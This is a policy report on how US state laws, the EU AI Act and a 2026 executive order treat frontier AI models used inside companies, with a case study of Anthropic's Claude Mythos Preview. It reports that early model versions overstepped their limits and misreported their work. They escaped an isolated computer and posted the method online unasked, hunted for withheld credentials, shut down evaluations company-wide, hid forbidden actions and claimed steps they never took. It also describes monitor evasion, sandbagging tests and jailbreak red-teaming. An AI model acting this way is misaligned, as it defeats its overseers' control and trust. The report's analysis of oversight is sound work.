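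SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to find a problem may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. The new protection also covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Kokotajlo wanted employees to be free to criticise a safety case online, but SB 53 doesn't give them that right. It also doesn't protect someone who reveals a secret model merely because the public might want to know about it.

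### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Legislators later amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on internal use closely follow California's. Companies must cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

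Law firms describe the coverage of New York's act differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an extra condition from the bill before its amendment, that a model's computing costs exceed $100 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as following a common template that uses California's definitions and thresholds.

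Illinois became the third state to use the template when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word but sets shorter deadlines, imposes higher penalties for repeat violations, and requires audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
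| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every quarter | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

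The audit is the biggest addition. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company to check whether the developer has complied with its framework and reporting duties, including those on internal use. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General are entitled only to a redacted version, so the auditor will know more than the officials who enforce the law.

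From January 2027, large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois. This is the only rule in the California and Illinois acts that makes development itself conditional on a filing. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but need not list any models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a frontier company.

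Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. California already requires the same, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counts stronger internal reporting duties among Illinois's additions. Illinois's section is weaker in court because it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary relief and lawyers' fees, and leaves employees to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

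### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the software that makes it usable. The act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service", which can include supplying it for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the corresponding clause lists only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model it has never sold is outside the act.

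Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a memorandum from December of that year, argues that most internal use is covered. It finds four possible routes in Article 2(1):

- The company puts a system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU.
- It places a system on the market by making it available there for business use, including its own business.
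- Its staff in the EU use the system, which makes the company a "deployer" there.
- People in the EU, such as the company's European staff, use the output of a system that runs abroad.

All four depend on some link to Europe. A model that runs on American servers and is used only by engineers in San Francisco might have no such link until its output reaches a European office.

The routes apply to systems, so Apollo's argument needs another step to cover models. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is on the market or in service. Apollo concludes that a model used inside a company is usually part of a system, because it nearly always needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work.

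The same recital also contains the best argument against Apollo's reading. It exempts a model that a company develops and uses for purely internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its AI research is purely internal, and a regulator could reply that research on the next commercial model is essential to the product. The regulator's argument seems stronger for a model that writes most of a company's code than for one that a few researchers are trying out, but no court has decided the question.

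Two research exemptions complicate how the AI Act applies. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo reads this narrowly, because another recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. It also borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals, which define scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it, but not one that helps build the company's next chatbot. However, the Act does not define scientific research, and Apollo concedes that the European Commission could include very large projects in the term.

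Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Apollo thinks it ends when internal deployment begins, but companies often test a model while using it, so it can be hard to say when testing has ended.

Apollo's narrow reading of the research exemption is convincing, because "sole purpose" would mean little if it covered commercial development. Its argument about models is weaker, because it relies on a recital to fill a gap in the binding text, and the recital partly supports the opposite reading.

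### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on what developers of the most capable models should report. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a report on it for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and this duty covers the model's whole life, including the period before release.

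Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasted the European rules, under which companies send information directly to regulators, with SB 53, which makes companies publish their risk assessments. The public therefore learns more about released models under the Californian approach. Neither approach informs the public about unreleased models, and European regulators may not receive a report until the company is ready to sell the model.

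Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had powers that no state office has under SB 53. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

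The first test of these powers will probably concern models that escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. By mid-October 2026 the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) described in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still studying the companies' answers.

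Constantin reported that lawyers already disagreed about whether the act applies, with some arguing that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches live systems is no longer confined to a laboratory, and the companies could reply that they had intended a simulation. A ruling would help define when testing ends, but might not settle whether the act covers ordinary internal use. The Commission could also avoid the dispute for any model already on sale in Europe, since the act clearly covers those.

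### What companies could disclose

The laws mostly leave companies to decide what a summary of internal-use risk contains. In a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what it should include. Their proposal applies to any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, safety evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure. Unlike Stix and colleagues, they include released models, because a public model can do just as much damage if it has access to the company's training code.

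| Category | What the company would disclose | Main costs of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and how far their abilities differ; scores on a few tests of AI research and coding; share of internal computing that goes to them | Reveals strategy, may speed up rivals, and tests are expensive |
| Usage | Types of task; whether models work unsupervised for seconds, hours or days; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
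| Safety measures | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Shows attackers, or the models themselves, where safeguards are weak |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its rules | Exposes poor practices and may discourage companies from looking for them |

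Charnock and colleagues would address most of these drawbacks by giving the public a general summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details through secure channels. For example, a company might publish that it uses models to write training code, but tell only a regulator which parts of the process the models control. It could also delay publishing how a new internal model relates to its public ones. This approach protects trade secrets better than it protects reputations. A company with weak safeguards has reason to hide them from a regulator too, and Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot remove that motive.

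Disclosure could also lower standards if a company points to competitors with weaker governance and argues that its own is good enough. Charnock and colleagues worry too that companies could treat any list as the most they need to do. The researchers do not estimate how much staff time reporting would take, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

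One proposal for companies unwilling to disclose everything is limited to four items: the worrying behaviours they monitor and their planned responses, the difference in abilities between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that experts review. The last may be the most useful, because a regulator can track a number over time. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the regulator would know that people were losing track of how the company makes its models, even without knowing anything about the models.

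Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Their definition of a significant change draws on *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, which proposes that companies update a report when something invalidates their earlier argument that a model is safe. A large jump in capability would require a full report, but if little had changed in a quarter, the company would need to do little more than confirm that the last report still held. This would close much of the gap left by California's three-month schedule, but the company would still decide whether a change was significant.

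### What regulators do not receive

Existing law comes closest to the list on safety measures and governance. In California, a company's framework must describe how it applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and handles models that evade oversight. The framework covers the company's general approach, which may differ from what it does with a particular model. The state laws do not require a company to say who can use its best model, how long the model works unsupervised, or how much of the training process people still check. A company can choose to include these facts in its quarterly summary. The European code goes further on usage by having companies describe how they have used a model to develop others, but it does not cover the share of changes that experts review.

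The state laws also do not require anyone to report a new model when its training ends. The AI Act might fill this gap. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the threshold for the act's strictest rules. The act presumes that a model meets this threshold at 10^25 training operations, so notice could be due before training ends. But a company that doesn't plan to sell the model in Europe can argue that the duty doesn't apply.

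Regulators will also struggle to check what they do receive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to, because its published framework creates a record that others can hold against it. That argument is less persuasive for confidential summaries, which competitors, journalists and most employees will never see. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither the California nor the Illinois act gives officials a right to test an internal model to check a company's statements. Federal testing runs under a separate executive order. The Commission can evaluate models itself, but it would first have to establish that the AI Act applies to a model kept entirely in-house.

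## Claude Mythos Preview: used inside, then withheld

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained. No state law required the company to announce this, and it said nothing for 30 days, until a badly configured website exposed the model. On 7 April, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for the model, which it did not plan to release to the public.

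### The 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a 24-hour testing period, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). During that time, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version, and nobody could yet use it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model writes and runs code with little supervision. Anthropic wanted some assurance that a misaligned model would not damage the company's own systems.

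Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They ran automated tests for bad behaviour, then suppressed the internal signals by which the model recognised a test and ran them again. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and monitored the results. They looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also measured how well it could evade safeguards and how much it could reason without writing anything down. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

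The model refused the thefts, and the team found no evidence that it consistently pursued goals of its own. It was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had made up. The team recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block.

Ten months earlier, Stix and colleagues had recommended much the same check, but they wanted an oversight board to decide. At Anthropic, the people who reviewed the recommendation also led the research that the new model would speed up.

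### What the review missed

The worst behaviour appeared only after staff started using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and message a researcher. The model escaped, got access to the wider internet and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

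In other cases it searched for login details that Anthropic had withheld from it, or published an employee's internal work against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, an early version took an action it seemed to recognise as forbidden, then tried to hide it.

Anthropic believes the model was recklessly trying to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. It found no clear cover-ups in the final version, but admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

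A single day of testing was unlikely to reveal this. If a model does something once in 100,000 interactions, testers need *n* interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, where

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n* = 0.95, so *n* ≈ 300,000.

Those interactions also have to resemble real work. Anthropic found that its automated tests could not convincingly imitate the very long sessions in which the worst incidents happened, and that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks across a whole company. The short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions. A longer review would catch more, but some failures will probably always appear first in real use, so monitoring after the review is at least as important.

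### The February risk report

On the day staff got the model, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and its first risk report under that policy, a periodic assessment of the danger from the company's models. The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. When Anthropic disclosed the date of first internal use in the system card, readers on an online forum asked why it had left Mythos Preview out of the report.

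Section 3.1 of the policy requires a risk report to cover "all publicly deployed models" at the time of publication. The report must also cover models that only staff use "when we determine that these models could pose significant risks" beyond those from the public models.

The critics argued that Mythos Preview obviously met this condition, since Anthropic had been worried enough to create a new review for it. At about that time, in February, Anthropic also began using an early version of the model to search open-source software for flaws, according to the company's public dashboard of the flaws it reports (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, put the risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

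In Anthropic's defence, the rule depends on what the company has determined, and its review had just found no sign of misaligned goals; the serious incidents came later. "Higher" also need not mean "significant" when the total is very low. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had timed the events to keep the model out of the report, but another pointed out that giving staff the model a day later would have been a safer way to do that. It isn't publicly known whether the report or the model came first that day.

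Anthropic probably complied with the policy as worded. But the rule is weak, because it lets the company decide, when it knows least about an internal model, whether that model is risky enough to report. In the system card, Anthropic described the rule more broadly, writing that risk reports cover "all of our models at the time of publication", which would include Mythos Preview if staff had access before the report was published.

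A second rule requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of any model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, but only if it releases the model. So for 42 days Anthropic's staff used the company's most capable model, including for training and security work, without any published assessment of the risk.

### The leak of 26 March

Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. Two security researchers found the files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) first reported this in Fortune, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, after telling the company, which closed the file store and blamed "human error". Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model, called it "the most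 capable we've built to date", and said that a small group of customers was already testing it.

In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other at cyber tasks and warned of a coming wave of models that would outpace defenders. It also planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software first, so it had been planning a restricted release before the leak. The public learned that the model existed 12 days before the announcement, through marketing material exposed by mistake, although Kokotajlo had expected secrets about internal models to become easier to keep as fewer employees needed to know them.

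The 7 April system card was Anthropic's first for a model it did not make generally available. SB 53 probably required some report on a restricted release, but the card went much further than the legal minimum and included the embarrassing incidents.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In the card, Anthropic wrote that it was withholding Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber capabilities. It added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic assessed four dangers under that policy: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and AI that automates research. Hacking is not one of them, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from these four remained low.

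The policy therefore seems to have left the company free to release the model. OpenAI's equivalent framework does have a category for cyber capabilities, and Nolan notes that in February GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated "high" in that category.

Anthropic also did not say who made the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Officer has the final word on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, but about the release itself Anthropic wrote only "we decided" in the card. Anthropic's most important decision to withhold a model therefore rested on a judgement outside its main safety policy, and the company could have reversed that judgement without breaking a published promise.

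The evidence behind it concerned exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. They had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to exploit flaws, and its ability to do so came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

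| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the browser Firefox 147 | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, and partial control in 29 more |
| Complete control of fully patched open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a short description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result is the most striking. According to Anthropic's system card, the model gets 250 attempts, so 181 successes is a rate of about 72%. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and other defences that a real attacker would have to beat. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models, though it had only a few other flaws to exploit.

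Outside testers found a similar mix of strengths and limits. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed a simulation of industrial systems and found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The institute also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

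The model's results with amateurs may matter more to the question of general release than its benchmark scores. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Skilled attackers could already do such work slowly, but a public release would have made it possible for people without their skills.

### The charge of marketing

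*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, but the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the restricted release "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without publishing details.

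Schneier may well be right about finding flaws, since Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of them. But the company said it was mainly concerned about exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues describe Mythos Preview's ability to develop them as one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally. Epoch AI, which gathered results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

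Anthropic had good reason to withhold details in April, because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still open to attack. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can check it against its hash. A match would prove that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw was serious. OpenAI had faced the same accusation of hype over GPT-2, but government testers confirmed much of Mythos Preview's claimed ability within weeks.

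Cost may have been another, less public reason for Anthropic to wait. The leaked drafts described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Cost and danger are both reasons to start with a small group of users, so the decision alone cannot show which counted for more.

### Project Glasswing

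Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The founding partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google develops its own frontier models, so Anthropic was letting a direct rival use a model it would not sell to the public.

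According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Software monitored three kinds of activity: work that almost never has a good purpose, such as building computer worms; risky work with some honest uses, such as writing exploits; and routine work, such as searching for flaws. The software did not block any requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. Anthropic relied mainly on its choice of users to prevent misuse.

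### Unauthorised access

Bloomberg reported in April that a handful of people whom Anthropic had not chosen, all users in a private Discord chat, had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's past naming habits, which hackers had learned by stealing data from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training work. The group did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

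Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos through a supplier. A spokesperson said the breach had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. TNW blamed the supplier's security as much as Anthropic's control over the model.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. His point about numbers is sound, because every new partner adds its own employees and suppliers. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that was a guess.

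The group is not known to have taken the model's weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it learned of the intrusion. Vetting alone is still weak protection for a restricted release, since Anthropic checked its partners and the intruders got in through a supplier.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

By 22 May most partners had each found hundreds of flaws rated high or critical, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Anthropic reported that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. The model also helped staff at a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

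Anthropic was also searching more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Here the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, or 90.6%, and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had said, or 62.4%. If the same share held for the rest, the total would be

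6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870 serious flaws.

By then Anthropic had reported about 530 of these serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. These figures probably understate the fixes, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

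*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by an analyst at the security firm VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's detailed list of findings after almost five months. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but Garrity could find only 202 in the list. The list also contained 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn and 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

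So the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). That is close to the 62.4% from Anthropic's reviewers in May, but far below the 89% in Anthropic's first sample in April, when contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude across 198 cases. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and may gain from casting doubt on a competitor's data. But Garrity relied on Anthropic's own records, and he agrees that such models are valuable for finding bugs.

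Withholding the model was meant to give defenders a head start, so the slow repairs weaken the case for it. If Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about October or November 2026. Most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known fix then. Large companies probably gained more from the delay, because they could repair their own code without waiting for volunteers.

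### Who gets the defensive tools

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had included few organisations from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

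Critics objected that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves with the best tool. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Who Controls the Glasswing Coordination Chain* described a "closed coalition" that most security teams could not join. Lindner worried that smaller companies would fall behind.

Anthropic answered that repairing widely used software also protects everyone who runs it, including small firms that never use the model. It added that other businesses could use tools built on its public models, which customers had used to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that open-source maintainers could apply for access. Anthropic consulted the US government on the expansion and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

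Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them would hurt is reasonable, and somebody had to choose if a general release was too dangerous. But Anthropic both supplied the model and decided who got it, and an organisation it turned down could not appeal to anyone else. The programme was also far too small. Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, Anthropic's 200 or so partners would be about 0.2% of the total.

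### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its 2 June post, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Within a week, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were now "robust enough". The two statements are consistent if Anthropic had given up, for the moment, on making the safeguards precise. Anthropic acknowledged that they were stricter than it would like and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it accepted this to release the model sooner.

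Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest users got practically the full model. The safeguards serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as public safety, because the distillation classifier helps protect the company's lead over its competitors.

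Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. Glasswing partners got a version without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. This let Anthropic decide which abilities to release, and to whom, without withholding a whole model.

| Model | Who can use it | Treatment of risky requests | Price per million tokens read / written |
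|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Cyber requests monitored but not blocked | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Everyone | Opus 4.8 answers | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Glasswing partners, with selected biologists to follow | Safeguards lifted in the user's field | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 (late 2026) | Vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply | Fewer restrictions than Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

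The arrangement depends on the classifiers working. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks such methods probably can't be prevented entirely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them before they do much damage. To help, it keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, which some business customers may dislike.

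The public got access to a model of the same class as Mythos Preview about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. That gap is a month longer than Buck's estimate of a typical insider's lead. Patel had argued that building classifiers makes a release burdensome for a company in a hurry. Anthropic reduced that burden by using broad classifiers first and planning to refine them later, which disadvantaged biologists and security researchers with legitimate requests.

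Soon after the launch, a US export-control order took both models offline for a time. Anthropic kept the two forms through several later updates. On 6 October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program, which had three levels of access and included Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security teams could now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decided who qualified.

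Mythos 5.2 followed, with the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the safeguards barely reduce what the public can do there. The difference in hacking is much larger by design. Fable 5 made no progress on any of the cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it with its classifiers set to block requests.

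## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

In early 2026 the Trump administration wanted American AI companies to move fast and beat China, and had little interest in safety rules. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the head of an intelligence agency decide which models are dangerously capable of hacking, and invites their developers to share those models with the government before release. By August, officials had written the detailed rules and decided not to publish them.

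### The May agreements

The government already had a unit for testing AI models, which a 2023 executive order under President Biden established as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept testing models, and its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Observers had expected the renamed unit to shift from safety to speeding up the industry.

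On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers can learn little about how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. CAISI did not say how early a company had to hand over a model.

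Some officials wanted to go further. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test any model used by federal, state or local government. The New York Times reported that the White House was also weighing an order to vet all new models before they reached the market. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials preferred a weaker version, in which the government would see new models first but could not block them. Of these proposals, the eventual order was closest to the weaker version.

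Within a week of announcing the agreements, the Commerce Department took the details off its website. The old link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

### The text of the order

Infighting over the programme's strictness delayed the order for weeks. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and the text that Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The biggest change was in how long the government gets with a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

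Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at hacking and sets the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share this work. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered.

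The other task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can

- ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The last item changes who chooses the partners in a restricted release. Anthropic chose its Project Glasswing partners itself, but under the order officials would help choose partners. An organisation they turned down would still have no right of appeal.

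Under another clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. Developers who do take part have little protection, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

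The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI may test such a model for biological risks under its own agreements, if the developer submits it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the opposite gap, since it leaves out hacking.

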